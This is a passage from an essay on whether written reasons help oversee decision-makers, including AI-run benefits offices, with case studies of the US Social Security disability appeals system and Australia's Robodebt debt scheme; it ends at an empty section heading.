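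A counterfactual also assumes the model will stay the same. The worker might wait four months for her hospital letter, then find that a new version of the model requires something else. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker could agree by contract to honour the counterfactual for a set period.

### Reasons as commitments

On one influential view, nearly every reason is something like a promise. Schauer made this argument in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", and restates it in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). He starts by observing that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he would carry one on other days with the same forecast. A California court ruled that a sand pile that had suffocated a boy was not an "attractive nuisance", roughly a hazard that tempts children.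 The court explained why sand piles in general were not attractive nuisances, so its reason also covered other sand piles.

Schauer concludes that whoever gives a reason is committed to it in later cases. Other people rely on it, and it is wrong to encourage that reliance and then undercut it. The commitment is presumptive, meaning that a good enough opposing reason can override it. If the office writes that a family doctor's letter alone is never enough, and next week pays a man who sent nothing else, the worker has grounds for complaint. A legislator who reads the principle can also object to it before the office applies it to another thousand claims, which he could not do if he saw only the worker's score.

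Lawyers are good at escaping such commitments. According to Stevens (2020), in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?*, a court must follow a precedent that applies to a new case or find a sufficiently good reason to distinguish the case. A determined office could find some difference in every file. Schauer replies that whoever has to explain away earlier words at least starts at a disadvantage. That disadvantage had little effect after *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), in which the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce racial restrictions in property deeds. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes the act of the state when courts enforce it. The same reasoning would have covered many wills and trespass cases, but the Court was unwilling to follow it there.

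Schauer also accepts that many judicial opinions justify a result that the judge reached on other grounds. This weakens his argument less than one might expect, because an insincere promise still binds the person who made it. A judge who decided a case out of sympathy is likewise committed to the general rule she wrote. Commitment is therefore one benefit that a stated reason can provide even when it wasn't the actual reason for the decision.

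Moral philosophers known as particularists hold that the same fact can count for a conclusion in one case and against it in another. For example, pacing for hours suggests good health in a claimant with a bad back, but illness in one with severe agitation. If they are right, a principle cannot settle every later case that seems to fall under it, but it can still require the office to name the fact that made the difference.

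Commitment gives officials a motive to write less, which is probably the bigger problem in practice. Schauer notes that a court facing an uncertain future may prefer narrow reasons that leave it free to decide later cases differently. The office's equivalent would be to write "in view of all the circumstances of your claim".

Lawyers can quote a court's past opinions back to it. An AI system that decides each claim afresh has no access to last week's letters unless engineers supply them, so the office has to commit to the reasons in its letters, and somebody has to check later decisions against them. Supplying the old letters would not necessarily help, since the system tightened its reading of "substantially limits" by following its own past decisions.

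*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes measures that would make such checks easier, including published principles for the whole system, stable logs of changes, and remedies that repair the rule as well as the outcome. Abiri's aim is for the public to recognise AI authority as rightful, but an inspector could also use the principles and logs to look for drift.

### Aims and forecasts

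A list of the aims an office weighed is of little use to a claimant, but it may be the most useful part of the file for a legislator. Suppose the office explained in its first year that it accepted family doctors' letters because sick people wait months for a hospital appointment, and refusing the letters did more harm than paying a few people who could work. In its third year, it mentions only the cost of wrong payments. Either position might be reasonable, but a legislator with both explanations can see that the office changed its aim without parliament deciding whether or when it should. If the office also lists the options it rejected, she can ask about them, for example what home visits would cost. The office can avoid such questions by writing that it balanced fairness, cost and dignity, or by listing only options that nobody wanted.

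A reader can check a forecast without trusting the office's account of its own thinking. Suppose the office predicts that at most 5 in 100 of the people it refuses for lack of a hospital letter will be unable to work a year later. If the figure turns out to be 30, the office's belief about those people was false, even if its staff sincerely held it. One person's outcome proves little, so forecasts suit auditors and legislators who can follow whole groups.

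It also requires someone to do the counting, and a duty to publish the results can discourage that. Allenbach and Zeckhauser's essay in *In Tribute* models this problem with a clean-energy firm that can run a pilot with a city before deciding whether to bid for a contract. The firm's expected payoff is 125 if it skips the pilot, 128 if it runs one and keeps the results private, and 112 if it runs one and a disclosure law lets a competitor obtain the results, so under the law it does better to skip the pilot. A benefits office that had to publish what became of the people it refused might likewise stop following them up. Parliament could give the follow-up to the national statistics agency instead.

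### Whether having to explain makes people more careful

Requiring reasons could also improve decisions before anyone reads the reasons, if people think harder about decisions they expect to have to justify. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, review psychological research on when such accountability weakens cognitive biases, has no effect on them or amplifies them. Hall (2015), a later review, cites their work for the finding that accountability can both weaken and amplify biases.

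Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017), a magazine about the US civil service, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. If they knew the audience's views, they could save effort by agreeing with them instead of anticipating objections from several sides.

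Under other conditions the effect can reverse. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, report that accountability sometimes makes people take contrary evidence more seriously, and at other times makes them defensive and more committed to projects that have already cost too much. In an experiment described in *Do the Right Thing*, professional staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could encourage them to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

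An ordinary refusal letter meets few of the helpful conditions. A human official would usually write it after deciding, to defend the decision before a tribunal whose preferences he knows. A better arrangement would require him to record his grounds before deciding, and would assign the reviewer at random. Cohen, a legal scholar who has studied how judges give reasons, concludes that giving reasons can rarely guarantee any particular value, because much depends on how the judges understand the practice.

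Much of this may not carry over to an AI system. The experiments studied people, who generally dislike looking foolish, and do not show that a system without that motive would become more careful. Timing might still matter, because a language model writes in sequence and what it has already written affects what comes next. An analysis can therefore change the model's decision only if the model writes it before deciding. Training could also create a counterpart to a known audience, if engineers tune the system on inspectors' ratings of its letters. Both points are conjectures. The psychological findings apply more safely to the engineers, suppliers and officials around the system.

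Software is easier to check than a human judge in one respect, because an inspector can have it decide the same case again with one fact changed and no memory of the first decision. To test whether a hospital letter would have changed the outcome, she could resubmit the worker's claim with one attached, several times if the answers vary, instead of relying on the office's explanation. She could also run the claim through the first-year version, if the office still had it. Wachter and colleagues recommend that decision-makers either compute counterfactuals at the time of the decision or keep a record of the model as it was then. An office that rents its model may be unable to keep that record, as Facchini's experience with disappearing models suggests.

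### What the cases can test

If these arguments are right, reasons should reveal drift when somebody can compare many of them, and seldom otherwise. A well-explained refusal might be reversed, but hundreds of such reversals might leave the policy unchanged if nobody compared them. This prediction would be weakened if a single letter exposed a gradual change, or if inspectors missed one despite having years of comparable reasons.

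Explanations of individual decisions should reveal wrong facts and misapplied rules more quickly, because the person affected knows her own circumstances. Writing them may also expose errors the institution had not noticed, since its staff have to work out what a rule does before they can explain it. Changes in the institution's aims should be much harder to detect this way.

A general principle is likely to restrain an institution only if someone with power over the institution checks its later decisions against that principle. If the institution can give way in one case and carry on as before in others, even a clear and correct statement of the law will probably change little. Forecasts are likely to lead to corrections mainly where an outside body measures the results. If people can notice and reverse a departure using totals alone, none of the six kinds of reason was necessary in that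 case.

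## US disability appeals: reasons turned into data that showed where judges went wrong

The United States has long run a much larger version of the benefits office, with human judges. The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays people who cannot do substantial paid work because of an impairment that will probably last at least a year or end in death. A state agency decides each claim first. If it refuses, the claimant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an SSA official who considers the case again with any new evidence. If the judge also refuses, the claimant can ask the Appeals Council, the last stage inside SSA, to review the ruling, and can then sue in a federal district court. In fiscal year 2005, the state agencies reviewed over 2.6 million claims, the judges almost 520,000, the Council over 94,000 and the district courts about 12,400, according to *Disability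 Programs* (2007), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

### What Congress could see in the totals

Judges ruled for 15% of claimants in 1960, 42% in 1970 and 58% in 1980. Congress became worried about the quality of the rulings and in 1980 ordered SSA to review more of them. Legislators had noticed a possible drift by looking at overall rates, without reading the judges' reasons.

SSA could not tell from the totals whether the judges had become too generous. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) suggests that part of the early rise came from changes in the law. A federal appeals court required more specific evidence about the jobs a claimant could still do, and in 1965 Congress relaxed the rule on how long a disability had to last. SSA nevertheless began by reviewing the judges with the highest allowance rates (the share of claimants who win). An association of judges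 sued, arguing that this interfered with their independence, though SSA had stopped choosing judges that way by then. SSA later issued a regulation promising not to single out judges or hearing offices, and reviewed only a small random sample of decisions.

A judge's allowance rate was a poor basis for correcting him, because a judge who allowed more claims might have had sicker claimants. To show that a judge was misapplying the law, SSA had to look at how he reached his decisions.

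### Reasons that repaired one file at a time

The Social Security Act requires SSA to give a claimant it refuses a statement "in understandable language" that discusses the evidence and gives the reasons for the decision. Judges issued hundreds of thousands of such rulings, so SSA had plenty of written reasons to turn into data. SSA also employed decision writers to help draft the rulings, so the person who wrote the reasons might not have decided the claim.

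When a claimant asks the Council to review a ruling, an analyst goes through the file and recommends what to do. The Council takes the case if the judge abused his discretion, made a legal error or lacked substantial evidence, or if the case raises a broad question of policy. It usually declines. In 2012 it refused 77% of requests and sent 18% back to a judge for a new decision (a remand). At least two of the Council's own judges have to sign a remand.

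Federal courts can also remand cases, and they increasingly did so because a judge had not explained his decision. In 1996 SSA issued rulings that specified more exactly what judges had to explain, such as the weight they gave to each doctor's opinion. The courts then began remanding cases because judges had not followed the new rulings. GAO found that remands made up between 36% and 62% of district court decisions each year from 1995 to 2005, averaging 50%, and first outnumbered decisions upholding SSA in 1998. Some SSA officials thought the 1996 rulings had contributed to the increase in remands.

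It mattered to claimants whether a judge's reasoning was sound. About 66% of those whose cases the courts sent back over that decade eventually won benefits. Some had become sicker during the long wait, so not every win shows that the first decision was wrong.

From each remand, one judge learned what to fix in one file. Ray and Lubbers write that the most common reasons for remand stayed much the same over the years, and that remands "alone were not changing behavior". Council members knew from experience which mistakes kept coming up, but they had no figures to persuade anyone to change a policy. GAO found that two SSA offices recorded the courts' reasons in somewhat different categories, and that the records were incomplete. In terms of the five steps, the reasons existed and reached people who could correct a single case, but nobody could compare them.

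This problem was known by 1987, when the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to other agencies' procedures, urged SSA to shift the Council's focus from processing cases to finding their common faults. It also said that SSA and Congress should consider abolishing the Council if nothing improved. For two years from 1995, SSA instead lent some of the Council's analysts to the hearing offices to help clear a backlog, which left the Council with a backlog of its own.

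### How the Council coded its reviews

The solution came partly from a failed reform. In 2006 SSA began testing a plan in the Boston region that would have replaced the Council with a new board, and the agency's engineers built electronic forms for recording what the board found in each ruling. After a new commissioner scaled the plan back, the engineers adapted the forms for the Council. The adapted forms became the Appeals Case Analysis Tool, which went into use in March 2008.

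Gerald Ray, a senior member of the Council, helped build the tool and was lead author of *A Government Success Story*. He and other members had noticed that SSA's policies could be drawn as a decision tree, with a correct path to each of about 2,000 possible outcomes. The main branches follow the five questions a judge must answer, as listed in GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017). Is the claimant working? Is her impairment severe? Does it match one on SSA's official list? If it doesn't, can she still do her old job? If she can't, could she do another job that exists in significant numbers?

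Suppose a warehouse worker has a damaged spine, and her doctor says she can sit for only an hour. Before ruling that she could do a desk job, a judge must state how long she can sit, which requires him to address the doctor's opinion. If he never mentions it, a reviewer can record the missing step without deciding whether she is disabled, and reviewers who disagree about that can still agree that the step is missing.

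The tool contains more than 500 questions of this sort, and an analyst answers only those that the case raises. *Request for Review Workloads at the Appeals Council* (2014), an audit by SSA's Office of the Inspector General, notes that all analysts had to use the tool. It combined fixed questions with space for narrative answers, and produced the one-page memorandum that the Council's decision-maker needed anyway. Analysts therefore created the data as part of their ordinary work, which probably helped the tool survive when other quality projects lapsed. By 2012 the Council was distinguishing about 170 types of error.

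At first the data came only from rulings that claimants had appealed. From 2009 the Council also coded the courts' reasons for remanding cases. For fiscal year 2011 it set up a Division of Quality, which reviewed random samples of unappealed rulings, a police patrol in the sense used earlier. It sampled roughly 3,500 to 7,100 cases a year.

When the results showed that a judge kept making the same error, the Council could send him a short training module explaining the rule and common misreadings of it. When nearly all judges had trouble with the same rule, the Council took this as a sign that the rule was unclear and told the policy writers. A remand order doesn't show this difference, because it looks the same whether one judge or a thousand made the mistake.

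If the data showed something odd, the division could also pull 60 or more cases where it appeared, study some of them closely and report to SSA's executives. These reviews were meant to change later decisions and did not change the outcomes of the cases reviewed, except that staff could refer possible fraud for investigation.

### What a sample can detect

The size of the samples matters because a small one can hide a real change. Suppose judges overlook a doctor's opinion in 10% of rulings one year and 12% the next. Each sample gives only an estimate of the true rate, and the standard error measures how far chance typically throws such an estimate off. For the difference between two samples of n cases each, it is

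√(0.10 × 0.90 / n + 0.12 × 0.88 / n)

With 3,500 cases a year, the standard error is 0.75 percentage points, so the two-point rise is about 2.7 standard errors, above the threshold of about 2 that statisticians commonly use. With 400 cases a year, the standard error is 2.2 points and the same rise is only 0.9 standard errors, so an inspector who carefully read 400 rulings every year could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

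With a threshold of 2 standard errors, comparing two samples of 3,500 would miss this rise about a quarter of the time, and comparing two samples of 7,000 would miss it about 4% of the time. Even if none of the 170 error rates had changed, chance alone would make about one of them appear to move by 2.7 standard errors each year. So when a rate appears to change, it makes sense to read more cases of that kind before retraining anybody.

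The samples gave much less precise estimates for smaller groups. Spread evenly over SSA's ten regions, 3,500 cases would give each region 350. That is enough to estimate a 10% error rate to within about three percentage points, but a two-point rise in one region would be too small to detect reliably. With about 1,500 judges, each would have only two or three cases in the sample, so the Council needed the separate reviews of 60 cases to learn much about any one judge. Even those would reveal only large departures.

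Detecting slow drift takes years of comparable data as well as a large sample. If an error rate rises by one percentage point a year from 10%, each year's change is only about 1.4 standard errors, while the change from the first year to the fifth is about 5. But SSA revised the tool's questions twice a year. Rewording a question can create an apparent change in the judges' work or hide a real one, so somebody has to keep a core of questions fixed or recode a set of old cases under the new wording.

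A more serious gap was that the division's random reviews were mostly of awards. Ray and Lubbers acknowledge this and say the division still hoped to begin sampling unappealed refusals. In 2014 claimants asked the Council to review only about 37% of the rulings they could have appealed. If judges had started reading the law more narrowly, as the imaginary benefits office did, many of the affected cases would have appeared in neither the appeals nor the random samples.

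Software could code every letter that an AI-run office sends, which would remove the sampling error. But the questions would still need to stay comparable from year to year, and a person would have to check that the coding software had not changed too.

### Whether decisions improved

Ray and Lubbers call the results "impressive". Between 2010 and 2014, the share of cases that the Council sent back to judges fell from 21.8% to 14.3%. They also cite an inspector general's finding that the share of rulings with quality problems fell from 66% in 2010 to 28% in 2013. The inspector general had audited judges who decided unusually many cases and granted unusually many of them, so the finding is weak evidence about ordinary judges. SSA also reduced some judges' caseloads in those years, which might have improved their rulings by itself.

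The fall in the Council's remand rate is weaker evidence that judges made fewer errors than it looks, because the Council decides what to send back. The rate would also fall if the Council's own staff became more lenient or more hurried. The Council closed about 102,000 requests in 2010 and 162,000 in 2014. Multiplying these by the remand rates gives roughly 22,000 remands in 2010 and 23,000 in 2014, with a peak of about 31,000 in between. The rate fell largely because the Council turned down many more requests. More of the appeals may have been hopeless, but staff may also have been hurried. Four of the Council's officers each closed more than 3,000 cases in 2012, about twelve every working day, and the inspector general's 2014 audit found that the Council was not monitoring trends in the quality of its own work. SSA has since added random checks on the Council. In 2020 reviewers examined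 1,537 of its actions and referred 100 for a different outcome.

The federal courts are a more independent check. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Appeals Council Workloads* (2022) extends the figures to 2020. The table combines its figures with those from Ray and Lubbers, who calculated court remands as a share of new cases filed rather than cases decided, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

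| Fiscal year | Council remands, % of requests closed | Court remands, % of new cases filed | Court remands, % of court decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21.8 | 49.5 | |
| 2011 | 21.2 | 43.7 | |
| 2012 | 18.6 | 40.4 | |
| 2013 | 17.1 | 37.2 | |
| 2014 | 14.3 | 47.4 | 43 |
| 2015 | 13.6 | | 45 |
| 2016 | 12.0 | | 48 |
| 2017 | 10.4 | | 48 |
| 2018 | 11.8 | | 48 |
| 2019 | 14.6 | | 50 |
| 2020 | 14.6 | | 55 |

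Ray and Lubbers write that court remands declined, but this was true only up to 2013. Their table shows the rate rising ten percentage points in 2014. By the other measure, it then rose to 55% in 2020, and the inspector general concludes that it has stayed around 50% for decades. The Council's own remand rate kept falling until 2017 and was back at its 2014 level by 2019.

The Council may have let more faulty rulings through to the courts, which then sent them back. This would fit the years up to 2017, when the Council's rate fell and the courts' rate rose, but not the next three years, when both rose.

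The courts' reasons for remanding cases hardly changed either. In 2014 the most common, at 16% of remands, was that the judge had not adequately explained why he disagreed with the claimant's own doctor about what she could still do. It was still the most common in 2020, at 13%. The inspector general credits the Council's data with prompting changes to SSA's rules, including a ruling, published in 2017, on how to evaluate symptoms such as pain. Inadequate explanations about symptoms nevertheless accounted for 10% of court remands in both 2016 and 2020. They were not among the top ten reasons in 2014 or 2015, but their later appearance may be due as much to a change in how remands were categorized as to a new mistake by judges.

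It is debatable how much of this is the judges' fault. In *A Study of Social Security Disability Litigation in the Federal Courts*, Gelbach and Marcus (2016) argue that SSA and the courts have conflicting goals and resources, so courts would still rule against SSA in many cases even if both did their work adequately. They found that federal judges in the same district remand at similar rates, but that rates differ a good deal between districts in different parts of the country. In 2005, according to GAO, courts in the circuit that includes New York remanded 74% of cases, while those in the circuit that includes Ohio and Michigan remanded 35%. The study also found that federal judges "know little" about the path claims take before reaching them, as quoted in *Interesting Study On Federal Court Litigation* (2016), a post on a Social Security news blog.

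This is a good reason not to treat the remand rate as an error rate. But it explains the rate's level better than its national rise from 43% to 55%, because stable district habits could produce that rise only if the mix of cases between districts also shifted. Ray and Lubbers cited falling court remands as a sign of success, so the later rise counts against their case.

The best evidence of improvement comes from comparing judges. GAO used a statistical model to estimate how a typical claim would fare before different judges from 2007 to 2015, holding constant factors such as the claimant's age and impairment. The chance of success could be as much as 46 percentage points higher before a judge at the 95th percentile of generosity than before one at the 5th. That gap narrowed by 5 points over the period. SSA officials credited better quality checks and training, but SSA had never evaluated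 whether its five types of quality review worked, despite spending at least $11 million on them in 2016. That year it cut back two of the five to move staff to clearing claims, much as it had done in 1995.

The coded reasons showed SSA where judges' explanations went wrong, and probably helped make judges a little more consistent. They did not lastingly reduce the rate at which courts rejected those explanations. In 2022, fourteen years after the tool went into use, SSA formed a steering committee to find out which factors lead courts to remand its decisions. The tool recorded that judges failed to explain their disagreements with doctors, but not why. Many judges and claimants' lawyers had told GAO in 2007 that the cause was too many cases. Gelbach and Marcus found little association between judges' caseloads and results in court, which casts some doubt on that explanation.

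### Whether coding narrowed judges' judgement

Scott's warning about simplified pictures suggests that judges would start deciding cases to suit the questions. Ray and Lubbers say that the decision tree was meant only to check that a judge had considered each required issue, never to dictate conclusions. But SSA also built the same paths into software that judges use while deciding cases, and into another program for the state agencies, so those users had the tree as a guide to making decisions as well as a way of checking them.

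The remaining differences between judges suggest that the decision tree left them a lot of freedom. A gap of roughly 40 points on identical claims would be hard to explain if judges had merely followed the tree. Under the law, a growing share of cases also reached the last two of the five steps, where the questions need the most judgement. SSA made 29% of its disability decisions at those two steps in 2000 and 49% in 2014.

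Coding could narrow judgement in subtler ways that these figures would not show. The number of judges with very high or very low allowance rates fell, which might mean that SSA had corrected errors or that unusual but defensible judges had moved towards the average. A judge might also learn to write a better paragraph about the doctor's opinion and go on deciding as before. The questions mostly test whether a ruling addresses the required points. None of the published results measures whether more of the right people received benefits, which is what the mandate calls for.

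In its 2013 recommendations, the Administrative Conference (ACUS) tried to limit the pressure on judges. It observed that judges' allowance rates diverged enough to suggest inconsistent decisions, and it wanted SSA to use statistics to choose more cases for review. But it said that the selection criteria should be neutral and announced beforehand, and that SSA should not use the selection of a judge's cases to evaluate or discipline that judge. This protects judges' independence but somewhat weakens the fifth step, since a judge who ignores the assigned training modules faces few consequences. An AI-run office would have no such independence to protect, so it could make corrections compulsory. But it would also apply any mistake in the decision tree to every claimant at once, with no dissenting judges to show that another reading was possible.

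### The tools by 2026

By 2015 the Council was using language-processing software to find rulings likely to contain certain errors, and people reviewed each case it flagged. In a later paper, Ray and Sklar, by then both former SSA officials, proposed writing disability policy in a more structured form so that AI could help apply it. According to the inspector general's 2022 report, the Council still used its case system to store analysts' findings and data on court remands, and SSA drew on both for training and rule changes. It is unclear whether analysts still answer the same questions in 2026.

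The Council was still operating in September 2025, with 45,173 requests waiting, according to *Appeals Council Statistics*, a web page from the company Chronicle Legal. Courts were still finding fault with many of SSA's decisions. Under a federal law, SSA pays the claimant's legal fees in almost every case that she wins in court or the court sends back. SSA reported 8,447 such payments for 2025, according to *EAJA Awards For 2025* (2026), a post on the same news blog. Courts had remanded 9,340 cases in 2020. The two counts measure different things, but they give little sign that the problem has gone away.

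## Robodebt: hundreds of tribunal rulings that did not stop an unlawful scheme

The Social Security Administration at least wanted to know where its judges' reasoning went wrong. In Australia, a government department kept using its method of calculating debts even though members of an independent tribunal repeatedly explained in writing that it was unsound.

From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services used tax records to claim back welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The scheme became known as Robodebt because it was largely automated, though it used simple arithmetic rather than AI. It was unlawful from the start, so it was not a case of drift. It is mainly evidence about the second part of steering, which is redirecting an institution after somebody has found the fault.

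The Department of Human Services collected debts and paid benefits through the agency known as Centrelink. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the law on benefits.

### How averaging creates a debt

The law tied benefits to a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office knew only what each employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) describes how the scheme used these totals. A computer compared the tax office's figure with the income a person had reported, and the department asked her to explain any discrepancy. If she did not reply, or the department rejected her explanation, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in that period and treated the result as her actual income.

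Suppose a student can claim $500 a fortnight (rates are simplified and all sums are in Australian dollars). She keeps all of it if she earns up to $200 that fortnight, and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that. For half the year she works full time, earning $1,600 in each of 13 fortnights, and claims nothing. She then has no work for the other 13 fortnights, so she claims the payment, truthfully reports no income and receives the $6,500 she is entitled to.

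Her employer kept her on its books all year, so the tax office has a single figure of $20,800 for the year. The system spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives $800 each. It therefore counts her as having earned $800 in every fortnight when she was out of work. That is $600 above the limit, so it calculates that she was overpaid by $300 each time. Over 13 fortnights this makes a debt of $3,900. The department also charged a 10% "recovery fee", which brings the total to $4,290.

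If she had really earned $800 every fortnight and reported none of it, the $3,900 would have been correct. Averaging works for people with steady pay. Before Robodebt, staff used it sparingly, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that their income was regular. Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. A man who earned $400 every second fortnight and hid it would average $200 a fortnight, which is within the limit.

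Officials had good evidence that the method worked badly. In 2014 Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging with debts staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023.

The first version of the scheme covered 866,857 discrepancies. The government later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion, according to extracts from the Commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Ministers had expected the scheme to save $4.772 billion. It saved about $406 million and cost about $971 million, a net loss of $565 million. In September 2025 the government offered victims another $475 million, according to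 iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims*. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

### Who gave reasons, and to whom

Lawyers at Social Services gave the first reasons against averaging in late 2014, before the scheme began. They advised that a debt calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The department told Human Services that the plan would need a change in the law. Human Services officials kept the plan but removed the references to averaging from the proposal sent to a cabinet committee. The version ministers received said there would be "no change to how income is assessed". The Commission concluded that this was likely to mislead any minister who did not already know what the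 officials intended.

The people with debts received much less explanation. The department gave them an income figure and a period, and expected them to disprove the figure, sometimes with records from five years earlier. They could not tell from a yearly total that a computer had assigned part of it to weeks when they had no work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found in 2017 that the department had not explained the system clearly to recipients or to its own staff. The Commission said the process was at times "impenetrable".

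The fullest reasons came from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions at the request of the people affected. Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, heard one such case in early 2017. He put several questions of law to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply left two of his questions unanswered and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. On 8 March 2017 Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain.

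Carney's reason was a general principle that applied to any other debt the department had based on averaged tax data alone, so a reader could use it to correct the department's rule as well as the single decision. He made four more such rulings that year. The government did not renew his appointment in September 2017, but The Canberra Times reports that Holmes found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny.

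Accounts differ slightly on how many rulings went against averaging, but 431 is the better-supported figure. Kyrou gives that number, citing the page of the Commission's report, and so does The Canberra Times. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, told parliament that the Commission had found 424. The Commission published a corrected edition of its report four days after the first, which may explain the difference.

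The count of rulings against averaging runs from 2016 to 2022, so it includes some made after the scheme had ended. Only some of the rulings held that averaging was unlawful, while others found that it had not shown the debt to be accurate. The tribunal accepted averaging in about 114 further cases, so members rejected it in roughly 79% of the 545 cases. Holmes found that the rulings in the department's favour had not considered the relevant parts of the statute.

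### Why the rulings changed nothing

A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt or force a recalculation, but the tribunal had no power to stop the scheme. Its first-tier hearings were private, with only the applicant present. It did not publish the rulings from these hearings, so later applicants could not find them or cite them.

Either side could ask for a second hearing. Both had to attend it, and the tribunal usually published the resulting decision. People who had won had no reason to ask for one. The department had a reason if it thought the rulings were wrong, but its lawyers reviewed them and found no legal error to challenge. An organisation that accepts a ruling as correct would normally change its practice, but Human Services complied only in the individual case and kept averaging everyone else's income.

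An internal advice from May 2018 recommended against an appeal because the case would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and risk undermining the whole approach. Social Services then dropped an appeal in that case. Officials sometimes said they chose not to appeal because they were concerned for the recipients, but the Commission was sceptical, and this advice suggests that avoiding publicity was at least part of the reason.

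The department also argued that tribunal members disagreed, so it could choose which reasoning to follow. This argument had some merit, since the rulings did not bind later members and about one in five favoured the department. But the department helped prolong the disagreement by not telling members in later cases about the adverse rulings, or that it had chosen not to appeal them. The Commission found that this breached the department's duty, as a government litigant, to help the tribunal reach the right decision.

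Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the department's appeals branch, told the Commission that she had never read Carney's ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* reports that she said a branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person a year, which would be a burden on busy staff but still possible.

The department already had a document summarising the tribunal's cases about the scheme, so nobody needed to read every decision. By 18 May 2017 the summary included Carney's ruling, with a note that there were no grounds for appeal, and Bundy had sent it to the department's chief counsel. Software that read every decision would have removed Bundy's excuse, but it would probably have produced a similar summary and sent it to the same people.

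The chief counsel accepted that she had failed to set up a system for monitoring legal issues in the tribunal's rulings. In early 2018 she sent one of Carney's rulings to Renée Leon, the new secretary, and most senior official, of Human Services. Leon asked, "Did we make an error?" The chief counsel said the department had not. According to the Commission, the chief counsel knew by then that the department's own analysis had found no convincing argument for averaging. Leon had the correct reasoning in front of her and the authority to act on it, but she relied on her lawyer's opinion of it, as senior officials usually must.

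By January 2017 journalists, welfare groups and Human Services' own staff were publicly making the kind of complaints that fire-alarm oversight relies on. The Ombudsman began an investigation and asked Social Services for its legal advice. Social Services first withheld its 2014 advice. It then sent that advice with a new opinion that took the opposite view, and falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet the earlier concerns. The Commission found that officials had probably sought the new opinion to justify continuing the scheme. The Ombudsman relied on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments cited his report for years to defend it.

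The first two of the five steps held for the tribunal's rulings, because members recorded their reasons and nothing suggests that they had other, unrecorded ones. The third mattered less than it did for the coded reasons in the American disability appeals, because Carney's single ruling identified the fault in every debt of the same kind. The fourth failed for ministers and the public, who did not receive the rulings. The fifth failed even for the officials who did receive them, because none used the rulings to stop averaging and the tribunal could not force them to.

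The department's own reasons failed at the second step. Neither its promise to cabinet of "no change" nor its usual defence that it averaged incomes only as a "last resort" matched what it was doing. Bundy said that it averaged incomes after two failed attempts to contact someone, although it could have asked that person's employer for pay records.

It is hard to say how much publication would have helped. Kyrou, a judge who heads the tribunal's successor, believes that under the new rules the tribunal would have taken steps to address the scheme by March 2017. There is reason to doubt this, because the government heard most of the objections through public criticism that year and carried on. But after leaving the tribunal, Carney set out his argument in a journal article in April 2018. Unlike the unpublished rulings, the article worried officials at Social Services enough that they asked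 a private law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice. In a draft of August 2018, the firm agreed that the averaging was not permissible. The department paid for the advice but never had the draft finalised.

Publication would probably have helped most by letting other people with debts use the rulings. A lawyer who had read dozens of them could have advised clients to refuse to pay, or taken a case to court sooner.

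### What ended the scheme

The change came through the courts. In February 2019 a woman named Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. The department recalculated the debt within days and, in the Commission's view, tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. In March government lawyers advised that she had a good chance of winning, and recommended asking senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, about the scheme as a whole. Officials took five months to prepare and send the request. Meanwhile, Deanna Amato had brought a similar case.

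The Solicitor-General's opinion arrived on 24 September 2019. A barrister who considered it advised in October that the government had no arguable defence to Amato's claim. The opinion did not reach the responsible minister, Stuart Robert, until 29 October. Ten days later he told the department to stop using averaged tax data to raise debts, and on 19 November he announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. Lawyers began a class action the same day. The government closed the scheme on 30 June 2020.

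That announcement came thirty-two months after Carney's first ruling and roughly three to four years after the earliest adverse rulings, which date from 2016. The delay affected many people. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews in the phase before 2017 and 928,751 in the two later phases, so about four fifths of these reviews came after the scheme's faults had become public.

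That response credits the Federal Court with ending the scheme, but according to the Commission, ministers acted on the Solicitor-General's opinion, which the department had sought because of the lawsuits. Social Services' lawyers had raised the same objection to averaging in 2014, and Carney had explained it in 2017. But the Solicitor-General was one of the government's most senior lawyers, and ignoring his opinion would have meant defending the scheme in open court with no good argument.

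### What has changed since

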